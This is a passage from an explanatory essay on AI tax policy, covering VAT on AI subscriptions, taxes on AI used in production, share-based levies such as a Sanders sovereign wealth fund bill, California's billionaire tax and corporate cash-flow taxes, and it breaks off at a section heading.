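The government still collects tax when the firm sells something to a household. Suppose a design studio pays $24 for the subscription, including $4 of VAT, and then sells a wedding invitation design for $500 plus $100 of VAT. If it has no other purchases, it deducts the $4 and sends the government $96. The AI seller sends the other $4, so the government receives $100, or 20% of the $500 price, and has taxed the AI once, as part of the design.

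In practice, VAT does not fall only on final users. Schools, hospitals and banks are often exempt, which means they charge no VAT on what they supply and cannot reclaim the VAT they pay on purchases. The reverse charge, which makes the buyer account for VAT on imported services, at least stops an exempt bank from saving 20% by buying AI abroad instead of from a domestic company.

VAT also depends on who the buyer is rather than how they use the AI. A freelancer too small to register for VAT pays the tax when using AI to write an advertising campaign, while a company director who writes a personal letter on the firm's account probably pays none. The firm should not reclaim tax on private use, but few inspectors will investigate a claim of $4 a month.

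### What subscribers already pay

OpenAI has charged Japan's 10% consumption tax since January 2025. Businesses with negotiated contracts generally report the tax themselves, under the reverse charge, while other customers pay it to OpenAI and get an official tax invoice. In Taiwan, OpenAI adds 5% for customers who have not given it a local VAT number, according to its *Taiwan VAT and eGUI*. In November 2025 it began adding 7.5% in Nigeria, which raised the price of ChatGPT Plus from 31,500 naira a month to about 33,860 (*ChatGPT users in Nigeria to pay more as OpenAI adds 7.5% VAT*, The Guardian Nigeria, 2025).

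Standard VAT rates in the European Union run from 17% in Luxembourg to 27% in Hungary. A seller can register in one member state and pay the VAT for all of them there. An OpenAI invoice quoted by a customer of Dexxter, a Belgian bookkeeping service, has a registration number from this scheme, so OpenAI appears to use it. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, an Irish subsidiary serves customers in the EU, and an American company serves those in the UK, where the rate is 20%.

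VAT raises the monthly price of an AI assistant plan from €28 to €33.32 in Cyprus and €35 in Croatia, according to the price list in Fyxer's *Introducing VAT in the EU*.

Sellers distinguish businesses from households mainly by asking for a tax number. OpenAI warns customers in *Updating billing information, Tax ID, and VAT ID* that it may remove an invalid number and charge them tax. Anthropic determines location from the billing address, which on most plans comes from the customer's payment card, though customers can ask for a fixed address. A customer in Hungary with a Luxembourg card might therefore pay €3.40 of tax on a €20 subscription instead of €5.40.

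### American sales taxes

The United States has no national VAT. Most states designed their sales taxes for physical goods, and each state decides which services to add. Since the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, a state can require sellers with no office there to collect its tax. But that power doesn't help if the state doesn't tax software used over the internet.

As a result, online software is taxed unevenly across the US. Slack's *Sales tax and VAT* lists only New York, Texas and the District of Columbia as places where customers of its workplace messaging service pay sales tax. Discourse's *Sales tax* lists five states for its online forum software. These lists depend partly on where each company sells enough to be required to collect the tax. OpenAI lets customers request a US sales tax exemption, so it evidently collects sales tax in some places. If New York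 City's full rate of 8.875% applies to a $20 monthly subscription, the tax is $1.78 a month, while a customer in a state that doesn't tax online software pays no sales tax.

American sales taxes also lack VAT's credits, so a business that buys software for its own use often pays the tax and cannot reclaim it, as with Chicago's cloud tax. Connecticut comes closer to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend, since it charges 6.35% on online software for personal use and 1% on online software for business use. Other states could copy that distinction without having to define a token, though the 1% rate still taxes business inputs.

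### Reasons to tax AI in production

Korinek has also argued for an exception to production efficiency. In *Steering Technological Progress* (2025), he and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, note that a firm developing a machine to replace workers counts its own savings but ignores the lower wages of workers elsewhere. If the government could compensate those workers cheaply, it would do best to let the firm go ahead. When redistribution is costly, a tax on labour-replacing machines can leave people better off, even though it makes production less efficient. The tax makes such machines less profitable to develop, so inventors turn to tools that make workers more productive.

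Korinek and Lockwood accept this argument for the early part of the transition and say that similar reasoning applies to taxes on computing and tokens. They say it no longer holds once labour has lost most of its value, because there is then little left to complement. A flat token tax would also be a poor way to steer how AI is used, because a nurse who uses a model to treat more patients would pay the same rate as a company that uses it to close a call centre.

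*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives a different reason for taxing AI in production. The argument for production efficiency assumes that the government can set a separate tax for each kind of worker. In the paper's model it cannot, so better-paid workers can work less, earn what lower-paid workers earn and get the same tax treatment. This limits how much the government can redistribute.

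Suppose cognitive workers, such as accountants, earn $50 an hour, while manual workers earn $25 an hour and work 40 hours for $1,000 a week. An accountant can earn $1,000 in 20 hours. If AI lowers the accountant's pay to $40 an hour, it takes 25 hours, so cutting hours to earn the same as a manual worker becomes less tempting. AI therefore makes redistribution easier, and the best policy in the model is to subsidise AI and tax traditional capital such as machinery.

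The advice reverses once AI pushes cognitive pay below manual pay. Growiec and colleagues say this happens when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. If accountants earn $20 an hour for a 40-hour week, a plumber on $25 an hour can earn the same in 32 hours. If AI cuts accountants' pay to $15 an hour, the plumber needs only 24 hours. Once cognitive pay is lower, more AI makes redistribution harder, so the government should tax AI and subsidise machinery and manual work. Paying everyone a basic income does not change the result.

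This gives governments a sign to watch for, but it is hard to use. The model has only two kinds of workers, while in reality pay would fall below that of manual workers at different times in different occupations. Translators might earn less than electricians years before surgeons did. The model also shows whether to tax or subsidise AI, but not how high the rate should be. Lawyers and programmers still generally earn more than manual workers, so for now the model supports a subsidy.

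Weinzierl doubts that the choice of tax matters most. Rich countries already tax consumption heavily, and Americans can deduct many kinds of saving from their taxable income, so even their income tax resembles a consumption tax for most households. In the published version of their paper, Korinek and Lockwood credit Weinzierl with the point that current systems may be fairly well prepared. He worries more about a society in which most people don't work, and suspects that equal payments to everyone would not help people through the change. He suggests subsidising work instead, including meaningful work that is unpaid today. Korinek and Lockwood answer that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as social contact or political stability.

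### Poorer households, free chatbots and business customers

Consumption taxes take a larger share of income from poorer households, because those households save a smaller share of what they earn. Suppose a tax takes 10% of all spending. A household that earns and spends $20,000 pays $2,000, or 10% of its income. A household that earns $200,000 and spends $120,000 pays $12,000, or 6%. If the government divides the $14,000 equally, each household receives $7,000, so the poorer one ends up $5,000 better off and the richer one $5,000 worse off. But money that pays for transfers can't also replace lost payroll tax. A government could instead tax each household's income minus its saving, at rates that rise with the amount spent, as Korinek and Lockwood suggest.

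Growiec and colleagues find that a consumption tax whose revenue goes back to everyone equally reduces inequality, but by less than a tax aimed at capital, because it also falls on wages, which are spread much more evenly than wealth. In the United States, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Their calculation assumes everyone spends the same share of income. The rich save a larger share, so the advantage of a capital tax is probably larger than they estimate.

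Free services are a smaller problem. Taxing paid subscriptions gives people a reason to use a free chatbot instead. If advertisements pay for the chatbot, their cost ends up in the price of the advertised products, and VAT applies to those. If investors pay for it, nothing is taxed. Korinek and Lockwood's general remedy for a good that can't be taxed is a higher tax on something people use with it. For chatbots, that would mean phones or broadband, which people also use for many other things.

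The bigger limitation is that businesses buy much of the AI. For instance, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, which mostly serve businesses. If households bought a quarter of the $100 billion of AI that OpenAI and Anthropic sell in a year, a 3% tax on final use would raise $750 million worldwide.

A general consumption tax avoids this, because it applies to whatever businesses make with AI. Americans consume about two-thirds of GDP, or roughly $20 trillion a year, so a national tax of 1% with no exemptions would raise about $200 billion. That would replace about a tenth of payroll tax revenue, and the government would never have to decide what counts as AI. Actual consumption taxes exempt a lot of spending, often including rent and health care, so raising that much might take a rate of 2%. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing every American tax with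 a consumption tax would take a rate of about 37.5%.

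## The case for taking company shares

A government can also take shares in an AI company instead of a portion of its revenue. Anthropic, for example, is losing money but was worth about $1.5 trillion at its November offer price. A 3% tax on its revenue would raise about $2 billion a year at the current pace, in cash that the company wants to spend on computing. Anthropic could give the government the same value without using any cash by issuing one new share for every 740 that exist.

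A government that holds 2% of a company gets 2% of whatever the company later pays its shareholders, whether the company earned the money at home or abroad.

If a tax is paid in shares, the company and the tax authority don't need to agree on what the company is worth. Suppose the company says $600 billion and the tax authority says $1 trillion. A 2% tax in cash would be $12 billion or $20 billion, and lawyers could argue about the difference for years. Two per cent of the shares is the same number of shares at either valuation. If the company later collapses, the government's shares lose their value too, so the company never has to borrow to pay tax on wealth that no longer exists.

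### From a yearly levy to a single one

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a levy of this kind in a 2021 essay. Each year, companies above a certain size would give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would make yearly payments to every adult citizen. Altman expected AI to move income from workers to the owners of companies and land, so his levy covered all large companies, whether or not they made AI.

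In 2022, the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman suggested a much lower rate. Large companies based in G20 countries would pay 0.2% of the value of their stock each year, and could pay in new shares if they were short of cash. Saez and Zucman expected this to raise about $180 billion a year.

*Sharing the Algorithm*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, limits the idea to firms that make generative AI, which produces text, images, music or code. These firms would hand over shares only once, because even a low yearly rate would eventually give the government control, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz don't want. They argue that the public has a claim on the companies because developers trained their models on millions of copyrighted works without permission. They also want displaced workers to share in the profits and the public to have a voice in the boardroom, since an owner can see a company's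 plans before a regulator does. They leave the rate to politicians.

Paying with shares has a small precedent. In 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement in which Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, gave a 23% stake to people who had sued it for collecting images of their faces.

### How the stakes add up

Suppose a company worth $1 billion has 100 shares and an investor owns 10 of them. If the company issues 100 new shares to the government, the investor's stake falls from 10% to 5%, and its value falls from $100 million to $50 million. A "50% tax" paid in new shares therefore doubles the number of shares. Giving the government a 5% stake takes only about 5.3 new shares for every 100 existing ones.

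A yearly levy builds up more slowly. If a company with 100 shares issues the government two new shares for every 100 each year, it has 102 shares after one year and about 122 after ten. The government then owns about 22 of those, or 18%, and the investor's stake has fallen from 10% to 8.2%. A yearly levy at rate *r* gives the government a stake of 1 − 1/(1 + *r*)ⁿ after *n* years.

| Levy | New shares per 100 | Public stake after one year | After ten years | Years until the public owns half |
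|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saez and Zucman | 0.2 a year | 0.2% | 2% | about 350 |
| Illustrative 2% levy | 2 a year | 2% | 18% | 35 |
| Altman | 2.5 a year | 2.4% | 22% | 28 |
| Senator Sanders | 100, once | 50% | 50% | none |

The table assumes that the government keeps every share. Saez and Zucman would let governments sell their shares, and Altman's fund would give some to citizens, so neither plan has to end in public control. Private owners lose the same percentages whatever the government does with the shares.

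A yearly levy takes a larger part of the return than its rate suggests. If a share would otherwise return 7% a year, a 2% levy cuts the return to about 4.9%, nearly a third less. The company owes the levy even in bad years. A one-time levy doesn't reduce the return on later investments, provided investors believe the government won't repeat it.

### Whom the Sanders bill would tax

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) on 18 June 2026. It would tax any corporation or partnership whose AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year, counting companies under common ownership together. The bill counts AI data centres, the computing equipment used in them, AI services and advanced robotics as AI businesses.

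"AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. Ten thousand chips that each did 10¹⁵ calculations a second would need about twelve days at full speed to do that many. The Treasury would have to adjust the threshold every year as training methods improved. Otherwise, developers would eventually escape the tax by building equally capable models with fewer calculations.

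The threshold matters less than it seems to, because the other three categories are so broad. Anyone who sells chips for AI data centres is in the equipment business, so NVIDIA would have to hand over half of itself. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* adds Tesla, Waymo and Dell to the list. (The headline is wrong about the month. The estimate is $1,000 a year.)

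Most of the money comes from this breadth. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office puts the public's half at $7 trillion at June's valuations. Half of Anthropic at its November offer price would be about $750 billion, roughly a tenth of that. The $7 trillion estimate assumes that the tax would not lower share prices, an assumption Reason doubts.

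The $200 million sales threshold creates a cliff. A company with sales of $199 million owes nothing, while one with $201 million gives up half its shares. The owners of a $4 billion company just over the threshold could save $2 billion by turning away a few customers. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention graduated rates, which would reduce the problem.

### New shares, and the shares after those

The Treasury would receive half of every class of the company's shares, all of them newly issued. The company would have to issue them even if its charter capped the number of shares or required a shareholder vote. If it underpaid, the Treasury's stake would rise to 60%.

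Whenever the company later issued shares to anyone else, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury, so the public would keep its half. This would apply to shares for employees, even those promised before the law passed.

The matching rule would do more damage to investment than the first levy. Suppose a company is worth $200 million after paying the tax, and private owners hold half. It needs $20 million for a project that will be worth $30 million. If it sells new shares to pay for the project, the company will be worth $230 million, and the matching rule will keep the private owners' portion at half, or $115 million. The new investors' shares must be worth the $20 million they put in, which leaves the old owners with $95 million, down from $100 million. They would therefore reject the project, even though it would be worth 50% more than it cost. Selling shares would make sense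 only for projects worth at least twice their cost.

If the company borrows the $20 million, it is worth $210 million after subtracting the debt, and the old owners' stake is worth $105 million. So the rule would push AI companies to borrow, which is risky for firms with heavy losses and large computing contracts. Some might use loans whose interest rises with profits. Investors would treat these loans much like shares, but the bill's definition of equity appears not to cover them.

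### Splitting companies and voting the shares

Many of the companies also have other businesses. The bill would give them 90 days to separate out their AI business, and the public would then take half of that business alone. The separated company could not belong to a non-AI company, share directors with one or form joint ventures with one. Amazon, which is also a retailer, would apparently have to spin off its AI data centres and give up its stake in Anthropic. Separating the businesses would be hard for Google, because its search engine now depends on its AI models and runs in the same data centres. The bill also has rules against moving a company's legal home abroad to avoid the tax.

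Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered both halves of this design. Taking a proportional slice of existing shares is simple, and it gives the government allies, because other holders of the same shares also want dividends. But a slice of the whole company includes businesses unrelated to AI. Moving the AI into a separate entity avoids this, though the parent company could then shift value away from that entity, whose shares nobody trades. Sanders would reduce this risk by cutting the ties between the parent company and the AI entity.

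A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would hold the shares. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Members could not have worked for a covered company in the two years before their appointment, or join one for five years after leaving. The president could remove them only for neglect, inefficiency or wrongdoing.

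The commission would vote the shares and appoint as many directors as its stake allowed. Those directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even when this hurt the company's financial interests. The commission would have to publish its votes at least quarterly, and could not use its seats to coordinate competing companies.

With exactly half the votes, the commission could block almost anything but could not pass a motion alone. That suits Sanders, who told reporters he wanted the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no", as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports. The commission would have far more power than Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed. Reason objects that directors who vote against profit will shrink the fund. The trade-off is real, and a bill meant only to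 raise money would have taken shares without votes.

### Where the $1,000 would come from

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

The fund would raise this money without selling shares. Sanders said that it would come from dividends, and acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. As the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. NVIDIA's operating income is running at about $310 billion a year. If the companies instead paid dividends of 1% of their value, the fund would get $70 billion, or about $200 a person. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that a fund could borrow against its shares,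 but then the public would owe interest on the loan and would be betting that the shares would rise.

Unlisted companies bring back the valuation problem that payment in shares was supposed to solve. The Treasury would value them at least once a year, using their latest share sale, an appraisal or another reasonable method. If the estimate were too high, Congress could spend money that had not been received as dividends.

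Payments would also rise and fall with the market. Alaska, which pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, paid $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The AI fund would hold shares in a single industry and average their value over one year, so if prices halved, the payment would soon halve too. Sanders's office argues that the companies would bear such losses, not the federal government. The government would have put in no cash, but the public would bear half of any fall in the companies' value. People who had come to rely on the money would lose income, perhaps just as AI companies were laying off their own staff.

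### Promises, gifts and purchases

Companies could also volunteer a share of their profits. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which an AI developer would promise to give away a rising share of any profits above an extreme level, such as 1% of world output, now about $1.2 trillion a year. Developers would make this promise before anyone knew which firm would earn that much. If the clause took 20% of profits above that level, a company that earned $2 trillion would owe $160 billion, and one that earned NVIDIA's current profits would owe nothing.

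The main attraction of a company's promise to share exceptional profits is that it costs the company little to make today. It also takes nothing from the ordinary returns that investors need. But it depends on how the company measures its profit, and someone would have to enforce it against what would by then be one of the most powerful companies in history. A shareholding doesn't depend on profits passing a threshold.

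OpenAI wants a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic has proposed a sovereign wealth fund (a government-owned investment fund). In an essay in June, Amodei also suggested taxes on "relevant companies", higher capital gains taxes and investment accounts for everyone.

OpenAI went further in private. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported early talks on a public ownership deal. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, the company proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its equity to start a public fund, and had discussed the idea with White House officials for more than a year. A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or a one-time sum of about $150 for each American. That stake is much smaller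 than Sanders's half, and a donor chooses the terms. A company that offers shares to the government writing its safety rules may hope for something in return.

President Trump likes the idea of the public becoming "a partner" in AI companies, and his administration already holds stakes in other companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts stakes in 20 private companies, including Intel and IBM (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*). Some are ordinary shares, while others are warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, or golden shares, which carry a veto.

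The August 2025 Intel deal shows how a negotiated stake differs from a levy. The government bought about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, using grants it had already awarded to Intel but mostly not yet paid out. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The deal diluted Intel's existing shareholders but brought the company money, whereas a levy would have diluted them without bringing in any.

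Cato's objection to public AI funds applies more to levies than to purchases. Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil that the state already owned, while Sanders would take shares from private owners. The justification in his bill is that AI is a public resource, because companies built it from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. That is a fair reason for model companies to pay something, but a weaker reason to take half of a chipmaker, whose products depend little on that material. Much of the writing that trained the models also came from people outside the United States, who would get nothing.

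### What the courts might do

One of companies' two main constitutional arguments would be that the levy violates the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. If courts called the levy a taking, the Treasury would have to buy its $7 trillion of shares at market value, which would make the plan pointless.

Congress has very broad power to tax, and governments have collected taxes in things other than money. In *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster packers paid in shells. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that issuing new shares only dilutes the old ones, which stay with their owners. They think the biggest hurdle is fungibility, meaning whether the government is asking for something interchangeable, like money, or for a specific asset. Listed shares are close to cash, but no court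 has decided whether they are close enough, and shares in an unlisted company are less like cash.

They also quote the legal scholar Ari Glogower's summary of what makes courts suspect a taking. A payment looks less like a tax if it falls on particular owners instead of a broad group, concerns a particular piece of property, and has its proceeds set aside by the government for a particular purpose. Sanders's bill has each feature to some degree, since it would take shares from a few companies and place them in a dedicated fund. Saez and Zucman's small levy on all large companies would be easier to defend.

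The other argument is that the levy is a "direct tax". The Constitution requires Congress to divide any direct tax, except an income tax, among the states by population. A state with 1% of the population would have to supply 1% of the tax, even if it had no AI companies, so a direct tax on AI shares would be unworkable. The bill tries to avoid this by calling its levy an excise tax on AI activity. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the excise label is possible, but concede that in economic effect the levy would probably look like a property tax. A court that agreed might treat it as a direct tax and strike it down.

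### What investors would expect next

A levy on shares that already exist cannot undo the investment that created them, but it makes investors less willing to fund the next company. The risky $100 venture described earlier attracts investors because its payoff averages $110. If the government takes half of every company that succeeds, the average falls to $55 and nobody funds the venture. If it takes 5%, the average falls to $104.50, and some ventures that were only just worth funding no longer get funded.

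Sanders's levy would apply to every company that later crossed the $200 million line, so new investors would have to plan for it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that even their smaller levy would reduce investment, and that public directors might also delay some projects. They think the harms of AI are worse, and that enthusiasm for AI shares would survive the levy. That last claim was a reasonable guess for a stake of a few per cent. A legislature could test it by starting with a low rate, although investors would then wonder when the rate would rise.

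Investors can plan for a small, permanent yearly levy. This is one advantage over a large one-time tax, which governments rarely convince anyone they won't repeat.

### Founders' votes

Many technology companies give their founders special shares with extra votes, so that they keep control after selling most of the company. Suppose a company has 90 ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 founder shares with ten votes each. The founders own 10% of the company but have 53% of the votes. If the Treasury received 90 new ordinary shares and 10 new founder shares, as Sanders proposes, it would have half the votes and the founders would have 26%. If it received 100 ordinary shares instead, it would still own half the company but would have only 34% of the votes, the same as the founders.

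Anthropic's arrangement is harder to copy. Its October 2026 filing created a single share, held through a company belonging to its seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except electing most of the board, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). Under Sanders's rule, Anthropic would have to issue a second share of that class to the Treasury, but two shares cannot each carry 50.1% of the vote. Congress could avoid this problem by writing a standard public share into the law, with fixed rights to votes, board seats and profits, which is another of Bearer-Friend and Polcz's options.

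### California's vote on billionaires

A related idea is to tax the owners' wealth. California's Proposition 40 would have charged residents worth more than $1 billion a one-time tax of 5%. The healthcare workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for health care.

*The 2026 Billionaire Tax Act*, submitted by Jimenez (2025), shows how much work it takes to value companies for a wealth tax payable in cash. It would have valued an unlisted company at its book value (roughly assets minus debts) plus 7.5 times its average yearly profit. For an AI company that had never made a profit, this formula would have counted only book value, which excludes nearly everything investors are paying for. The measure therefore set a minimum value based on the price of any share sale in the previous two years. A company with a book value of $20 billion and no profits would have counted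 as worth $100 billion if investors had recently bought shares at that valuation.

Founders of unlisted companies would also have been presumed to own at least as large a share of the company as their share of the votes. A founder with 3% of that $100 billion company and 30% of the votes would have been treated as owning $30 billion of it. The tax would have been $1.5 billion, half the $3 billion the shares were worth, unless the founder could prove the lower figure with an appraisal and clear and convincing evidence.

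Billionaires without enough listed assets to pay could have deferred the tax and given the state 5% of whatever they later took out of the company. This would have worked much like a 5% non-voting shareholding, and the state would not have needed to know the company's value until the owner cashed in.

In November 2026, voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2%. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to Hwang's *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, also opposed the proposition. The union plans to try again in 2028, but voters narrowly approved a rival measure, Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Only another ballot measure can undo the ban, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

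The same voters extended a higher income tax on people earning more than about $371,000, and Washington's voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million. Voters were clearly less willing to tax what people own than what they earn, but the result doesn't show that they dislike taxing the rich. The defeat is also weak evidence about a levy on companies, because much of the campaign concerned billionaires leaving the state and no longer paying its income tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that a state such as California could adopt their share levy alone. If it tried, a court would probably have to decide whether a levy paid in new shares counts as a tax on the shareholders' financial assets.

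## The case for taxing profits and capital income in general

Corporate and personal income taxes already apply to the companies and people who make money from AI. Some economists therefore want governments to avoid special taxes on chips, data centres, tokens and AI shares, and to rely on taxes that treat every industry the same way.

Analysts disagree about how heavily to tax profits and capital income. The Tax Foundation, the Cato Institute and ITIF want neutral rules for investment and no AI tax. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, also expect little from an AI tax, but they would tax capital income more heavily. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank critical of corporate tax avoidance, wants at least stronger taxes on profits and investment income and treats AI taxes as possible additions.

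### Why treat AI like everything else

A neutral tax doesn't influence which technology a company uses or which industry an investor backs. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, published by the Tax Foundation, compares AI taxes to an imaginary 19th-century tax to slow railways. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* adds that large technology firms can absorb higher AI prices more easily than small businesses.

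A general profit tax also needs no definition of an AI chip or a token. It applies equally to a model company, a chipmaker and a bank that earns more because it uses AI. A tax on model revenue would miss the bank's extra profit, and this matters because the users of AI may benefit most from it. Lautz and colleagues cite research finding that most of the benefits of new technologies go to people other than the innovators.

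Neutrality is a weaker guide where an industry harms its neighbours, as railways did. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) recall in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, an ITEP brief, that railways cut through homes and farms when the United States had neither a corporate nor a personal income tax to share out the profits. A neutral profit tax would have helped share out those profits, but it would not have addressed the damage to homes and farms.

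### How a profit tax can reach rent

A cash-flow tax applies to the money a business takes in minus the money it spends, including on investment. The business deducts the full cost of a machine in the year it buys it (called expensing) but cannot deduct interest.

Suppose a profitable company invests $100 in chips, the tax rate is 21% and investors need a 10% return. Deducting the $100 saves the company $21 of tax on its other profits, so it puts in only $79 of its own money. The table compares a project that earns exactly the normal return after a year with one that earns more.

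| | Project pays $110 | Project pays $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own money | $79 | $79 |
| Tax on the payoff | $23.10 | $31.50 |
| What the company keeps | $86.90 | $118.50 |
| Return on its own money | 10% | 50% |
| Government's gain | $0 | $8.40 |

The last row accounts for the $21 the government didn't collect at the start, which would have grown to $23.10 at 10% interest. The government therefore gains nothing from the first project and $8.40 from the second, which is 21% of the $40 of rent.

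If the company had to wait a year to deduct the $100, it would pay $2.10 on the $10 profit from the first project, reducing its return to 7.9%, and it would not invest. With expensing, the government can raise the rate without discouraging the first project. At a 25% rate, that project still returns 10%, and the government's gain from the second rises to $10.

*Corporate tax reform in the wake of the 2025 tax law* (Gale, Looney and Patel, 2026) proposes a 25% cash-flow tax for the United States. It estimates that switching to a cash-flow tax at the current 21% rate would raise about $400 billion over ten years, ending most special tax breaks another $200 billion, and raising the rate to 25% about $900 billion. These estimates assume that companies don't change their behaviour. The plan would also tax imports and exempt exports, making it a destination tax.

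The tax is no longer neutral if companies can also deduct interest. Suppose the company borrows its $79 at 10%. A year later it owes $86.90, exactly what it keeps from the $110 project, so it breaks even. If it can also deduct the $7.90 of interest, it saves a further $1.66 in tax and makes a profit. It would then accept a project paying as little as $107.90, even though lenders need 10%, so the tax system would be subsidising investment that isn't worth its cost.

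Expensing also works only for a company with profits to deduct from. An AI model company with losses has to carry the deduction forward, and American law lets those losses offset at most 80% of its taxable income in any later year. If it waits five years, the $21 tax saving is worth about $13 today. A profitable company such as Alphabet gets the full $21 immediately. Gale and colleagues accept that a cash-flow tax needs extra rules for companies that spend more than they earn.

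### What American companies pay now

President Trump's 2025 tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, moved the US much of the way towards this system. It made bonus depreciation permanent, so companies can expense AI chips, and it restored expensing for domestic research. But companies can still deduct interest, which turns expensing into a subsidy, and the law loosened the cap on those deductions. Gale and colleagues cite Congressional Research Service estimates that tax rates on debt-financed equipment are well below zero.

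Buildings get less generous tax treatment than equipment. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for Cato, Michel (2026) notes that companies must still deduct the cost of most buildings other than factories over three to four decades. The owner of the illustrative data centre described earlier could deduct the $3 billion cost of its equipment at once but would have to spread out the deductions for most of the $1 billion building.

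The four technology companies below paid about $18 billion in federal income tax on $414 billion of US profit in 2025, or a little over 4%. The figures come from ITEP's *Corporate Tax Avoidance*, which divides the tax each company paid by the profit it reported to shareholders.

| Company | US profit | Effective tax rate | Saved through faster deductions | Saved through other listed breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
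| Alphabet | $144.4 billion | 7.9% | $3.3 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Microsoft | $100.9 billion | 2.4% | $13.6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Amazon | $89.0 billion | 1.4% | $10.5 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Meta | $79.4 billion | 3.6% | $17.5 billion | $8.2 billion |

The rates cover everything the companies do, from advertising to groceries. A 15% minimum tax on the profits that very large companies report to shareholders did little to raise these rates. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026), in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, blame the exceptions Congress wrote into the tax, including one for expensing.

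Michel argues that expensing is not a subsidy, because companies also deduct wages when they pay them. ITEP replies that a company that buys a $500,000 machine and pays for it over ten years can deduct the full cost at once, while a company that pays a worker the same amount over ten years must deduct it year by year.

If the ten yearly loan payments of $50,000 include 8% interest, the machine's cash price is about $335,500. Deducting that amount at once is worth the same today as deducting $50,000 of wages every year for ten years. The machine has an advantage only because the company can also deduct the interest, which is worth about another $25,400 today. Both sides therefore have a reason to limit interest deductions, and Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel point out that many supporters of expensing agree.

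### A delay and a loss

Amazon says that faster deductions help it in the short term but don't change the tax it ultimately pays, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Leverages New Tax Laws to Fuel AI Buildout*. This is true of any single purchase, because a company that deducts a chip this year can't deduct it again next year.

Suppose a company buys $100 of chips every year, and the chips last five years. If it deducts the cost of each purchase evenly over five years, its deductions total $100 a year. If it then switches to expensing, it deducts the full $100 for new chips immediately and continues to deduct the remaining cost of older ones, so its deductions rise to $180 in the first year. They then fall by $20 a year until they are back to $100. Over the first four years, the extra deductions total $200 and postpone $42 of tax.

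The company pays that $42 only when it stops buying chips. Until then, it has what Wamhoff and Gardner call an interest-free loan from the tax authority. If its purchases grow by 50% a year, it deducts nearly twice as much every year as it would have under the old rules. A building boom therefore increases the amount of tax postponed and lengthens the delay.

In the Tax Foundation analysis *Here's Why Corporate Taxes May Appear Lower After the OBBBA*, York expects most of the revenue lost under the 2025 law to come back. York estimates that each percentage point of the corporate tax rate will raise $16 billion in 2026, against $23 billion without the law, but that the gap will shrink to less than $1 billion by 2035. Lautz and colleagues find a similar pattern in Senator Warner's proposal to end expensing for AI data centres, which would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but reduce revenue from 2034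 onwards. They assume, however, that data centre investment grows by about 20% a year only until 2030. If that growth lasted longer, the revenue deferred by expensing would take longer to recover.

Faster deductions account for about two-thirds of the tax savings ITEP lists in the table. The rest are permanent and come from research credits, a lower rate on some income from foreign sales, and deductions for employees' stock options. Employees do, however, pay income tax on their gains from options.

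A delay can also cause a loss or a gain if Congress changes the tax rate in the meantime. A company that deducted $100 at 21% and paid 25% on the $110 payoff would earn only 4.4% on its own money. Gale and colleagues count this as a benefit of raising the rate, because the investment has already been made. But investors who expect the rate to rise would invest less.

### How far labour's share would have to fall

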